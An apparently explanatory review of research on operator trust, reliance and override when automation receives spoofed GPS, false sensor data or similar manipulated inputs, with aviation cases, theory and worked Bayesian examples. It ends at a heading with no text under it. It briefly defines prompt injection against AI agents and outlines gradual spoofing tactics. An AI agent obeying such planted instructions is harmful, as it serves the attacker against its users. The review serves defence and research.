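# Operator trust, reliance and override when automation is fed manipulated inputs

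## Manipulated inputs, trust, reliance and override: the basic ideas

Automated systems act on data from outside, such as satellite signals, sensor readings, files and web pages. An attacker can falsify these data before the system uses them, without altering the system itself. The falsified data are a *manipulated input*. Studies of the human side cover whether the person in charge notices the manipulation and what they do next. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this person the *operator*. The term includes pilots, ships' officers, drivers, drone controllers, plant staff and users of AI systems, as long as they can intervene.

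In March 2024 Dan Carey, an American Airlines captain, was flying a Boeing 777 over Pakistan at 32,000 feet, about 3,000 feet higher than the summit of Mount Everest. An alarm blared "pull up!", the order to climb at once because the ground is close. Tangel and FitzGerald (2024) reported in *Electronic Warfare Spooks Airlines, Pilots and Air-Safety Officials* that the cause was a counterfeit GPS signal, of the kind that armed forces transmit to ward off drones and missiles. Carey knew his height and recognised the alarm as false, but other pilots have pulled up when there was no need.

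### From the signal to the operator

The alarm came from the terrain awareness and warning system, which stores a map of the ground. Its forward-looking function depends on GPS, according to Clausnitzer (2024) in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A receiver computes the aircraft's position from satellite signals, and the warning system compares that position with the map. If the aircraft appears to be heading for high ground, the system issues a spoken and displayed order to climb, which the pilot may or may not obey. In GPS Daily's *False GPS signal surge makes life hard for pilots*, Thierry Oriol, another Boeing 777 pilot, told the news agency AFP that when the system compares false coordinates with the stored map, an obstacle can appear to be ahead of an aircraft in level cruise.

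The chain runs from sensor to automation to display to operator, and an attacker can enter it at several points. Two methods act on the radio signal before it reaches the sensor. *Jamming* drowns out the signal, so the receiver has none. *Spoofing* sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine and uses to compute a wrong position or time. Both threaten every global navigation satellite system (GNSS), including GPS.

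In *false data injection*, an attacker inserts or alters readings on their way to the automation or to its display. The target affects what the operator sees. If a false pressure reading goes to a plant's controller, the controller may open the wrong valve, and the operator may see the consequences on other gauges. If the attacker alters the display, the process can go outside its limits while the operator sees normal values. For an *AI agent*, an AI system that carries out tasks by itself with tools such as a browser or email, the corresponding attack is *prompt injection*, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent will read to make it follow the attacker's instructions.

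In all these cases the automation works as designed. This distinguishes a manipulated input from a broken machine, in which a part has failed, and from a hijacked one, in which an intruder has changed the software or taken over the controls. Over Pakistan the terrain system calculated correctly from a false position, and a mechanic who tested it afterwards could have found nothing wrong. The three problems can look alike to the operator. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew let it drift off course for a day. No attacker was involved, but a spoofed ship could run aground in the same way, with its crew just as unalarmed.

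Jamming is generally easier for the operator to notice than spoofing. CANSO's *Global Navigation Satellite System Interference Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), a paper from the trade body for air traffic control providers, notes that aircraft systems generally detect jamming and often alert the crew. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews may detect it late. But EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026) warns that no cockpit alert distinguishes the two, and that some side effects of jamming look like spoofing and vice versa. A crude false signal makes the map jump or the clock reset. A "coherent" attack, as the American business-aviation association NBAA describes it, starts from a close copy of the true signal at the aircraft's real position and then shifts the course gradually. This kind of attack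 is harder to detect, but also harder to carry out.

### Trust, reliance, compliance and override

Researchers distinguish trust from reliance, although in everyday speech a pilot who follows an instrument is said to trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that most later work cites, defines *trust* as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the automation will help them reach their goals when they are uncertain and have something to lose. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on what the automation does or shows without checking it.

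*Compliance* means following an alarm or an automated instruction. *Override* means acting against the automation's output, taking manual control or switching the automation off. By this definition, Carey overrode the terrain alarm just by flying on.

Research on alarms uses two of these words more narrowly. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is not acting while it stays silent. Joachim Meyer proposed this distinction in 2001 and developed it further in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). An attacker can exploit either habit. A false position can make a terrain alarm sound over open sea (a *false alarm*) or stay silent with a mountain ahead (a *miss*).

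In Lee and See's model, an operator's beliefs about the automation shape the attitude of trust, trust shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an action if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent this. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it, or distrust a position display but have nothing else to steer by. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their output, therefore argues that questionnaires suit trust and behavioural measures suit reliance, and that a study which swaps them risks measuring the wrong thing.

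The standard trust questionnaire comes from Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) ran a full validation of the questionnaire. In the first two studies, 540 people read short descriptions of AI systems such as a self-driving car, and those who read about a better-performing or more honest system reported more trust. The scores and a few background variables together explained over 70 percent of the variation in whether people said they would use the system.

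Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, measured what people did rather than what they said they would do. Seventeen US military aviators worked through simultaneous flight-like tasks on a computer, with automation that was right either 70 or 90 percent of the time. The type of task and the workload predicted how much they used the automation, but neither their general inclination to trust technology nor their trust in this particular automation did. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a weak link, but a broader review found a similar pattern. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed the studies that had measured both trust and use and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low. Where experimenters made the automation more reliable,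 trust ratings rose twice as fast as use.

Reliance can be high even when trust is low. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) doubted the competence of AI systems but still relied heavily on them, because the systems were always available and nobody judged their questions.

Pilots who report less trust in GPS after a spoofing trial may still not cross-check their position on the next flight. Filling in the twelve-item questionnaire also interrupts the task, so experimenters usually hand it out at the end, when the operator may already know about the attack. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* offers a three-item version for repeated use.

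### Misuse, disuse and calibrated trust

Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) supplied terms for describing how reliance goes wrong. *Use* is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. *Misuse* is over-reliance, which can show up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. *Disuse* is leaving automation unused or ignoring it when it would have helped. Lee and See add that misuse typically happens when people unknowingly violate an assumption the automation depends on. A manipulated input fits that description well, because the terrain system assumes its position is correct and the pilot may get no indication that it isn't.

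Lee and See propose *calibrated trust* as the remedy, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. Trust above that level is overtrust and leads to misuse, and trust below it is distrust and leads to disuse. Matching the automation's average reliability is not enough, though. Suppose a GPS receiver gives a correct position on 999 flights out of 1,000 and a false one on the flight that passes a spoofing transmitter. A pilot whose trust matches that long-run record is well calibrated overall but trusts the receiver far too much on the spoofed flight.

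This pilot's trust lacks what Lee and See call temporal and functional specificity. *Temporal specificity* is the degree to which trust follows the automation's capability from moment to moment. *Functional specificity* is the degree to which trust distinguishes one function from another, so that a pilot in a spoofed area doubts the look-ahead terrain alarm and the GPS clock but still trusts the engine gauges. Lee and See also distinguish trust based on knowledge of the automation's past performance, the process by which it works, and the purpose its designers built it for. Past performance is a poor guide during an attack because the attacker has changed the conditions that produced it. Knowledge of the process is a better guide, since a pilot who knows which systems take data from GPS can work out which of them to doubt.

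### Situational awareness and workload

An operator has to know what is going on to doubt the right instrument. The engineer Mica Endsley's widely used account of *situational awareness* divides this knowledge into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and foreseeing what comes next. A crew receiving spoofed signals can fail at any level. It may overlook a clock that has jumped back, or notice both the clock and a terrain alarm but treat them as unrelated faults. It may also diagnose the spoofing correctly but assume that the problem will end when the aircraft leaves the affected area, although EASA reports misleading positions later in the flight, such as during the approach. Experimenters often test the three levels by freezing a simulation, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions.

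Noticing, diagnosing and cross-checking all take effort. *Workload* is the mental effort that a task demands, and the usual instrument for it is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX. During a task or directly after it, the operator rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance. In the original version they also go through all 15 possible pairs of these and say which of each pair matters more to their idea of workload. The number of times a dimension wins, from 0 to 5, is its weight *w*, and the overall score on a scale from 0 to 100 is the weighted mean of the ratings *r*:

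workload = (*w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*₆*r*₆) / 15

A pilot who rates mental demand 80, time pressure 70, effort 60, frustration 50, performance 30 and physical demand 10, with weights of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 in that order, has a weighted NASA-TLX score of 66. Many experimenters skip the weights and average the six ratings, which gives this pilot a score of 50. Scores from the two versions are therefore not interchangeable. Hart, the scale's main developer, surveyed 550 studies in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later* (2006) and found that the unweighted version was more sensitive than the weighted one in some comparisons, less sensitive in others and equally sensitive in others.

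Hart also notes that nobody has established a "redline", a score above which workload is too high. A rise of ten points during an attack therefore shows that the attack demanded more effort, but not that the operator was near the limit. Ratings and performance also do not always change together, since people can maintain their performance by working harder. A crew that handles a spoofing attack without error may have little attention left for an engine failure, and a study that counts only errors would not detect this.

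### The four outcomes

At any moment the input is either true or false, and the operator either relies on the automation or overrides it. With the terrain alarm as the example, and counting obedience to the alarm as reliance, the combinations are these:

| | The operator relies | The operator overrides |
|---|---|---|
| **The input is true** | Correct reliance: the pilot climbs away from a real mountain | **Rejecting true data:** the pilot ignores a real mountain |
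| **The input is false** | **Accepting false data:** the pilot climbs away from a mountain that is not there | Correct override: the pilot stays level |

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on AI advice, describes the same pair of errors as over-reliance, accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance, rejecting right advice. It objects to studies that report only how often people agree with the AI, because that measure combines accepting right advice with accepting wrong advice. Studies of attacks can have a similar problem. An operator who overrides everything would score perfectly in an experiment that contains only false inputs, but would be dangerous in normal operation.

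Ignoring a true alarm and obeying a false one seldom do equal harm. Suppose that in some region 99 terrain alarms out of 100 are false. Obeying them all would mean 99 needless climbs, some through other aircraft's altitudes, while ignoring them all would mean flying into a mountain once. Airlines already face a version of this choice. Tangel and FitzGerald report that crews may be told in preflight briefings to ignore false "pull up!" commands at times. The FAA guide reproduced by the RNT Foundation, a navigation charity, lists mistrust of flight deck systems and delayed or inaccurate responses to alerts among the effects of interference on pilots. Pilots can thus keep ignoring an alarm after the attack has ended and the alarm is working again.

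The table leaves out the option of checking first. An *independent check* is a source of information that the same manipulation cannot alter, such as a radio beacon on the ground, a controller's radar or the view from the window. Whether operators look for one depends partly on *suspicion*, a state in which they suspend judgment and consider that someone may be deceiving them. It also depends on how much time they have. At 32,000 feet, Carey had minutes to think and a pressure altimeter, which needs no satellites. A crew descending at night among mountains has the same kind of altimeter but only seconds to act if the alarm is genuine.

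## Why a deliberate attack is harder to judge than a fault

In *Are pilots prepared for a cyber-attack?* (2018), Gontar, Homans and colleagues use a hydraulic leak in an airliner as their example of an ordinary fault. The leak is serious, but the crew can foresee roughly how it will develop. They get a warning of low pressure, perhaps followed by one of low fluid level. They have a checklist, and they can work out how the failure will affect the rest of the flight, for instance that the flaps will move more slowly. In an attack, they do not know which indications are genuine or whether any checklist applies. They may see no sign of interference, and they cannot tell whether another problem is about to follow.

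Faults can also confuse operators. Miller and Holley's (2022) *Assessing Human Factors and Cyber Attacks at the Human-Machine Interface* describes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019. In each case one faulty sensor led an automatic system to push the nose down, and the pilots faced so many alarms that they became confused and overwhelmed. Nobody had attacked the aircraft, but Miller and Holley argue that an attacker could produce similar conditions. Because a sensor fault is not deliberate, investigators can find out how the sensor fails and write a procedure for the next crew, whereas an attacker can change methods once crews have learned the procedure.

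Three theories describe how an operator copes with this. They come from research on suspicion of computer systems, on internet fraud and on decisions in the cockpit.

### Suspicion

*The construct of suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) treats suspicion as a temporary state in which a person is uncertain, perceives that someone may mean harm, and shows heightened mental activity, all at the same time. For example, a pilot whose cockpit clock has jumped back by several hours does not know whether only the clock is wrong or the whole navigation system, considers that someone may be transmitting a false signal, and starts comparing instruments and thinking up explanations. This would be ordinary troubleshooting if the pilot had not thought of an attacker, and distrust if the pilot had already decided what was wrong.

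*Suspicion, Trust, and Automation Final Report* (Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues, 2017), written for the US Air Force, includes a questionnaire that separates trust, suspicion and paranoia in the same way. In one item, people imagine that their computer is running slower than normal. Those who would just keep working score as trusting, while those who would be certain that something was very wrong and shut the machine down score as paranoid. Suspicious people would worry that a hacker may be at work but also try to think of other reasons for the slowness.

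According to the theory, trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. A crew that has used GPS for years without trouble feels little uncertainty about it and is slow to consider an attack. Suspicion takes mental effort, and an operator who is already busy has less capacity for it. A suspicious operator is still gathering information and so tends to delay an override, which a crew has time to do in cruise but not close to the ground.

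Calhoun and colleagues had 261 students choose routes for a simulated military convoy with the help of an automated adviser. During training, the researchers warned all of them that enemy agents might have hacked the adviser. It always recommended the best of three routes to some students, always the worst to others, and a mixture to the rest. Consistently bad advice aroused more suspicion than the mixture, although the researchers had expected the mixture to arouse the most because inconsistent advice should leave people most uncertain. An attacker who mixes false data with true may therefore attract less suspicion than one who falsifies everything.

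Some students also had to do extra arithmetic, work within 15 seconds per route, or both. Suspicion generally fell as these demands rose, as the theory predicts. The busier students were about as uncertain as the others but thought less about what was going on. These effects were small, with the quality of the advice accounting for about 5 percent of the variation in suspicion scores and mental load for about 3 percent. Since everyone had received the warning, it is unclear from the experiment who would have become suspicious without it. A warning may not be enough to raise suspicion anyway. *Operator Suspicion and Detection/Response to Cyber-Attacks on Unmanned Systems* (Gay, 2017) found that alerts alone did not make US Air Force personnel suspicious, though they could prompt a wider search for information.

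### Detecting a deception

Stefano Grazioli's model divides deception detection into four steps. He used it to study online shoppers, and Gontar and colleagues applied it to pilots. Suppose an aircraft is approaching a runway on a false guidance signal.

1. *Activation.* The pilot continually compares what the instruments show with what they ought to show. On the usual glide path of 3 degrees, an aircraft moving over the ground at 140 knots should lose about 740 feet a minute. If it is losing 1,000, the mismatch draws the pilot's attention.
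2. *Hypothesis generation.* The pilot thinks of explanations, such as a faulty speed reading or a false signal.
3. *Hypothesis evaluation.* The pilot tests each explanation against some standard, for example by comparing the aircraft's height with the height on the approach chart for that distance from the runway.
4. *Global assessment.* The pilot combines the explanations that have survived and decides whether the information is deceptive.

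A pilot who never considers an attack cannot reach the right answer this way, however obvious the mismatch, but considering one is not enough. *Where did they go wrong?* (Grazioli, 2004) had 80 MBA students visit either a real commercial website or a copy that differed only in six deceptive details, such as forged praise from authoritative sources. Prompting the students to consider deception helped only weakly. Skill at evaluating that hypothesis strongly distinguished those who caught the fake from those who missed it. An earlier experiment, *Deception on the Internet* (Grazioli, 2002), found that consumers noticed the clues but could not evaluate and combine them correctly. If the same holds in a cockpit, telling crews that spoofing exists will help less than teaching them how to test for it.

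*Detecting deception* (Johnson and colleagues, 2001) examined why some auditors are better than others at detecting fraud. Twenty-four partners in international accounting firms each reviewed four cases of companies that had committed fraud, without being told so. Many missed the frauds, but a few consistently detected them. The researchers attribute this success to interpreting each inconsistency in light of what the managers might be trying to achieve. A computer model of this strategy, with flaws added to match each auditor's errors, reproduced 84 of the 96 results.

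Pilots cannot always reason this way. An airliner can stray into a signal meant for drones or missiles, as Carey's apparently did. Because the airliner is not the target, its false position need not make sense as an attempt to mislead the crew. A pilot who looks for a reason someone would want to deceive them may find none and wrongly conclude that the cause is a fault.

On workload, the model most clearly implies that effort grows with the number of explanations to test. It doesn't include trust as a separate factor, but a trusting pilot would presumably accept an innocent explanation sooner. It doesn't predict override either because, as Gontar and colleagues point out, it explains how people decide whether information is deceptive, but not what they do about it. For example, a pilot who is fairly sure that an alarm is false may still climb to be safe.

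### Ambiguous cues without a procedure

In 1993 the psychologist Judith Orasanu and two colleagues proposed the cue-clarity account, in which the difficulty of a cockpit decision depends on whether the cues are clear or ambiguous and whether the crew has one prescribed response, several, or none. Orasanu and Martin (1998), in *Errors in Aviation Decision Making*, name the three kinds of decision. Ice on the aircraft calls for a *rule-based* decision, because experts know the one prescribed action. Picking an alternative airport is a *choice* decision, with trade-offs between several acceptable options. In a *creative* decision, no suitable option is available and the crew must invent one. Orasanu and Martin suggest that creative decisions may be the hardest, because the situation gives the crew the least support.

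Workload should therefore be highest when the cues are ambiguous and the crew has no prescribed response, and Gontar and colleagues argue that a successful attack produces both conditions. Experience is of limited help because people learn to read cues expertly through repeated exposure to valid ones, whereas pilots rarely meet an attack and the attacker makes the cues invalid.

The account is also relevant to override. Orasanu and Martin examined US accident reports in which investigators had found that the crew's decisions contributed, and crews commonly carried on with their original plan when conditions called for a different one. Part of their explanation is that changing the plan, for example by abandoning a landing, has drawbacks that the crew must justify, which is harder when the cues are ambiguous. They add that people under stress fall back on their most familiar responses. This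 habit could lead a crew receiving spoofed signals to change its plan or to keep to it, since the familiar response to "pull up!" is to climb and the familiar response to a slightly odd map is to keep following the route.

All the flights in this evidence ended badly, a weakness that Orasanu and Martin acknowledge in part. Accident reports leave out crews that carried on in similar conditions and landed safely, so the reports cannot show how often carrying on is a mistake. The account also adds little about trust, but Gontar and colleagues suggest that a pilot may mistake the effects of an attack for unreliability in the aircraft's own systems and trust those systems less.

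All three theories imply that an attack gives the operator extra mental work. Suspicion theory predicts that the operator will then pause to gather information, the cue-clarity account predicts that they will persist or act from habit, and Grazioli's model does not specify what the operator does next. None of the theories determines when overriding the automation would be right, which depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each mistake would cause.

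### When to obey and when to override

These figures are invented for illustration. Suppose an aircraft is in danger of hitting the ground on 1 approach in 10,000. The terrain alarm sounds on 99 percent of dangerous approaches. It also sounds on 1 safe approach in 10,000 in an ordinary region, and on 1 in 10 in a region with spoofing. Suppose also that a crash is 100,000 times as bad as an unneeded climb, that a climb always prevents the crash, and that a crew that ignores a genuine alarm always crashes.

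Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is genuine. In terms of odds, it is:

odds of danger after the alarm = odds before × (alarm rate in danger ÷ alarm rate in safety)

The odds of danger before the alarm are 1 to 9,999. In the ordinary region, the alarm multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, which makes them about even. In the spoofed region, it multiplies them by 0.99 ÷ 0.1, or 9.9, which raises them to only about 1 to 1,000. The crew should obey the alarm if the odds of danger, multiplied by the cost ratio of 100,000, exceed 1.

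In the spoofed region they come to about 99, so obeying an alarm is still right, even though about 999 alarms in 1,000 are false. People who hear many false alarms tend to respond more slowly or not at all, which is known as the cry-wolf effect. On these figures that would be a grave mistake, because ignoring the alarms would avoid only about 1,000 climbs for each crash it allowed.

An independent check can reverse the answer. Suppose a controller's ground radar shows whether the aircraft is clear of high ground, and is 1,000 times as likely to read "clear" when the aircraft is safe as when it is in danger. A "clear" reading then divides the odds of danger by 1,000. The table gives the results for a million approaches in each region.

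| | Ordinary region | Region with spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alarms | 99 | 99 |
| False alarms | about 100 | about 99,990 |
| Chance that an alarm means danger | about 50% | about 0.1% |
| Expected cost of ignoring an alarm, in unneeded climbs | about 50,000 | about 99 |
| The same cost after a "clear" reading | about 99 | about 0.1 |

Obeying an alarm does no more harm than one unneeded climb. In the spoofed region, once the radar reads "clear", the expected harm from ignoring the alarm is only a tenth of that, so the crew should stay on its path. In the ordinary region, the alarm is such strong evidence of danger that the crew should climb even if the radar reads "clear". So to justify ignoring an alarm, a pilot needs both a clear reading from the independent check and some reason to believe that spoofing is going on.

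The choice also depends on how much worse a crash is than an unneeded climb. If a crash were only 1,000 times as bad, obeying and ignoring an unchecked alarm in the spoofed region would be about equally good choices. An unneeded climb is more dangerous in crowded airspace, so the crew should give it more weight there.

### Two displays, one source

The radar reading is such strong evidence only because a false GPS signal cannot alter it. A second display that uses the same GPS receiver would add almost no evidence. Suppose a navigation display and a tablet map each show a wrong position on one flight in 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on only one flight in a million, so agreement between them is strong evidence that the position is correct. If both take their position from one receiver and a false signal causes the errors, they are wrong together on one flight in 1,000.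 Their agreement then shows that neither display has broken down, but not that the position is correct.

*Deception in evidential reasoning* (Pilditch, Fries and Lagnado, 2019) models this problem mathematically with a detective story. Two police inspectors report on whether a suspect is the mob's hitman. Before they report, the chance that he is the hitman is 10 percent. An honest inspector is right 95 percent of the time, but there is a 10 percent chance that both inspectors work for the mob, in which case they know the truth and always lie. Both report that he is the hitman. If corruption were impossible, their agreement would raise the chance that he is to 98 percent. With the 10 percent risk of corruption, it rises only to 47 percent, and the chance that the inspectors are corrupt rises to 52 percent. Even an unlikely shared source of deception thus removes much of the value of a second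 report.

In an online experiment, Pilditch and colleagues gave 180 people versions of the story and found that they reasoned poorly about the inspectors. When both inspectors reported that the suspect was not the hitman, which was likely anyway, the chance of corruption should have fallen to about 1 percent. Participants' estimates rose instead, and only about a tenth of participants answered that the chance had decreased. When the inspectors contradicted each other, corruption was impossible because corrupt inspectors would have told the same lie, but participants still put the chance at 25 percent on average. They reasoned better once a forensic expert and an eyewitness, both unconnected to the inspectors, added their reports. The participants were not trained operators, and few attackers lie all the time, but the experiment suggests that people can be too suspicious as well as too trusting.

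It can be hard to tell that two readings share a source. Modern air traffic control relies partly on ADS-B, a system in which each aircraft broadcasts its position, normally taken from GPS. Miller and Holley show how ADS-B links satellites, aircraft and controllers, so that a breach at one point can affect the others. A controller who reads an ADS-B position back to the crew may only be repeating false data from their own aircraft, whereas ground radar measures the position separately. At Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, attackers replayed normal readings to the operators, and more displays on the same feed would have shown the same readings.

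### Unknown rates and an attacker who adapts

The worked example assumes that the crew knows how often the alarm is false, but real crews do not, and they may not know whether they are in a region with spoofing. On the figures above, after a "clear" radar reading, the crew should override the alarm only if false alarms occur on more than about 1 percent of safe approaches. Spoofing causes false alarms on 10 percent of safe approaches, so overriding is justified only if the crew put the chance of spoofing at about 10 percent or more before the alarm sounded. A preflight warning about a particular region could justify that estimate. Without one, the crew has to guess, and a wrong guess can lead it to the wrong decision.

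An attacker can also change how often the alarm sounds in real danger, which the example kept at 99 percent. Normally a silent alarm lowers the chance of danger from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in a million. Suppose that the false position has nothing to do with the real terrain, so that the alarm sounds on 1 approach in 10 whether or not the aircraft is in danger. The chance of danger then remains 1 in 10,000 even when the alarm is silent. The expected harm of continuing equals that of ten unneeded climbs, so the crew should break off the approach whether or not the alarm sounds, unless an independent check shows that the way is clear. A crew that thinks of spoofing only as a source of false alarms would not see the need to break off when the alarm is silent.

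An attacker, unlike a fault, can respond to what operators do. Gontar and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows pilots' procedures could use them to control what pilots do if they follow the procedures automatically. If crews always obey the terrain alarm, an attacker can make an aircraft climb by setting it off. If they always ignore the alarm in a certain region, an attacker can lead them towards high ground there without silencing it.

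Cranford and colleagues (2021) recount how basketball referees adapted to deception. Defenders typically fall when an attacking player charges into them illegally, so referees came to treat a fall as a sign of a foul. Defenders then began to fall on purpose. The referees responded by calling fewer fouls, which reduced the number of fouls they called wrongly but made them miss more real ones. Operators who respond to spoofing by doubting every alarm likewise act on fewer false alarms but miss more real ones, and a missed alarm can be fatal.

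A procedure that requires an independent check is harder to exploit, because the attacker must falsify the radar as well as the GPS signal and make the two agree. But an attacker who can choose the moment can trigger the alarm when the crew has no time to consult the radar, and the right response in the worked example is then still to climb.

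## Experiments on automation that errs without an attacker

Most of what researchers know about reliance comes from experiments in which the automation errs without an attacker. The experimenter sets how often an aid makes mistakes, usually gives people other work at the same time, and records whether they notice the mistakes. Researchers who study attacks have adopted many of these tasks, measures and predictions, so weaknesses in the older work also affect theirs.

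### Trust after faults in a simulated plant

In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992), people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with three automatic controllers. They could leave the controllers on or do the work by hand. Lee introduced faults and asked the operators to rate their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

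In the first of four experiments, the effect of a fault on trust lasted for several trials, whether the fault was brief or continuous. One way to picture this is that trust on each trial depends partly on trust on the trial before. If 70 percent of a loss carries over each time, a fault that costs 20 points of trust still leaves a deficit of 14 points one trial later, about 10 after two trials and 7 after three, even if the plant has worked perfectly since. (The percentages are only an illustration.)

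The second experiment examined when people switch to manual control. Trust predicted this in combination with self-confidence. An operator who doubts a controller may still leave it on if they doubt their own skill more. In outline, Lee's model was:

use of automation now = *a* × earlier use + *b* × (trust − self-confidence) + personal bias

The model accounted for 61 to 87 percent of the variation in how much people used the three controllers. It also described behaviour in a third experiment with different faults, where the personal biases matched people's general attitudes to automation. Part of the close fit may come from the model's first term, since people tend to keep doing what they did on the last trial. The comparison with self-confidence still matters for attacks. A ship's officer who has not fixed a position by hand for years may keep following a GPS receiver they suspect, because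 they trust their own plotting even less.

Lee's fourth experiment showed that operators monitored a controller more often when they did not trust it. Muir and Moray reported the same pattern in 1996. They also found a strong correlation between trust and use, with people using the automation they trusted and doing the job by hand when they distrusted it. If operators generally behave this way, they will check the system with the best record least often, which helps an attacker.

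The link between trust and use may be less certain than these results suggest. FORRT's *Trust in automation. Part II*, an entry in the open-science organisation's atlas of replications, lists one attempt to repeat Muir and Moray's experiment. The 2021 attempt did not reproduce the original patterns.

### Complacency and automation bias

*Complacency* means monitoring automation less closely than the situation requires. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. The 40 participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed.

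The routine caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either low or high, for some participants, and switched between low and high reliability every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the participants with constant reliability were much worse than the others at catching the routine's failures. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, and varying the reliability made no difference. The harm therefore came from constant reliability combined with competing tasks, which is normal in an airline cockpit or on a ship's bridge.

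A missed failure does not by itself prove complacency, because someone with three tasks may be dividing their attention sensibly when they seldom look at a gauge that is seldom wrong. The comparison between the groups is better evidence. People with the same three tasks caught more failures when the automation had been less steady, so the group with steady automation could have looked more often but had no reason to.

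*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of searching for information oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which the operator fails to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when a crew keeps flying towards high ground because the terrain alarm hasn't sounded. It can also lead to a commission error, in which the operator follows a wrong prompt, as when a crew climbs in response to a false terrain alarm.

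Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency and automation bias and concluded that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. Both occur in experts as well as novices. Simple practice does not eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, though practice in which trainers make the automation fail may do more. Automation bias also affects teams, so a second pilot or a second officer on a ship's bridge is not a reliable safeguard, because both people may rely on the same display instead of checking for themselves.

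### False alarms and misses

Designers usually prefer false alarms to misses and set alarms to go off early, because they consider a needless alarm less harmful than a missed fire or collision. Meyer distinguished compliance with an alarm from reliance on its silence partly because false alarms and misses should affect these responses differently.

The argument depends on two probabilities. The *positive predictive value* is the chance that there is a danger when the alarm sounds, and it should govern compliance. The *negative predictive value* is the chance that there is no danger when the alarm is silent, and it should govern reliance. The table is based on an alarm that watches 1,000 situations, 100 of them dangerous. It shows the chance of danger during silence (100 percent minus the negative predictive value) because this makes the differences easier to see.

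| The alarm's performance | Chance that an alarm is genuine | Chance of danger during silence |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 90 dangers, 90 false alarms | 50% | 1.2% |
| Catches 90 dangers, 270 false alarms | 25% | 1.6% |
| Catches 45 dangers, 90 false alarms | 33% | 6.4% |

Tripling the false alarms halves the value of an alarm but hardly changes the risk when the system is silent. Operators should therefore respond more slowly to alarms but be no more anxious when there are none. If the system misses half of the dangers it used to catch, silence becomes about five times as risky. Alarms also become less valuable because a smaller share of them are genuine, so an operator who complies less after a run of misses is not necessarily irrational.

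Christopher Wickens, Stephen Dixon and others tested these ideas with simulated drones. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) compared flying with no aid, a perfect aid, and two aids that were 60 percent reliable, one that gave false alerts and one that missed failures. It also recorded where the pilots looked. In related experiments, people flew a drone through the legs of a mission while searching for targets and monitoring the aircraft's systems. They handled system failures less well when the aid gave false alarms, and did worse on the other tasks when it missed failures. The second result is probably because people who can't trust the aid to alert them to a failure keep checking the gauges, which leaves less attention for the search.

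The findings of Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display of Traffic Information*, fit this account. More false alarms made pilots less compliant with a traffic alert but improved their performance on a concurrent task. An alarm that sounds too readily is unlikely to miss a real conflict, so pilots can rely on it to detect conflicts while they do the other task.

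Later experiments found a less clear division between compliance and reliance. In several of them, false alarms reduced both, while misses reduced only reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, varied the predictive values of alarms and of silence separately and found a similar asymmetry. The predictive value of alarms affected reliance, but the predictive value of silence did not affect compliance. This may be because everybody hears a false alarm, which can damage the whole system's reputation, whereas a miss does damage only if the operator finds out about it.

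When people notice an error, a miss can reduce their trust more than a false alarm does. *Real-time Trust Prediction in Conditionally Automated Driving Using Physiological Measures* (Ayoub, Avetisian and colleagues, 2022) analysed data from 59 students in a driving simulator. The car drove itself while they played Tetris, and eight times they met a hazard such as a deer or a stopped bus. For one group, the car requested a takeover each time. For another, four of the eight requests were false, and for a third, the car missed four of the hazards. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 every 25 seconds, and the ratings averaged 8.0 with correct requests, 7.7 with false ones and 5.6 with misses.

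The false requests in this experiment did little more than interrupt the driver's game. The car also switched off its automation at every request, so drivers could not show distrust by ignoring a request and letting the automation keep driving. The result therefore applies to trust and does not show that drivers would keep complying after false alarms. The researchers had also told each group what kind of error to expect, and the victim of a spoofing attack may get no such warning.

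### When an aid is worse than none

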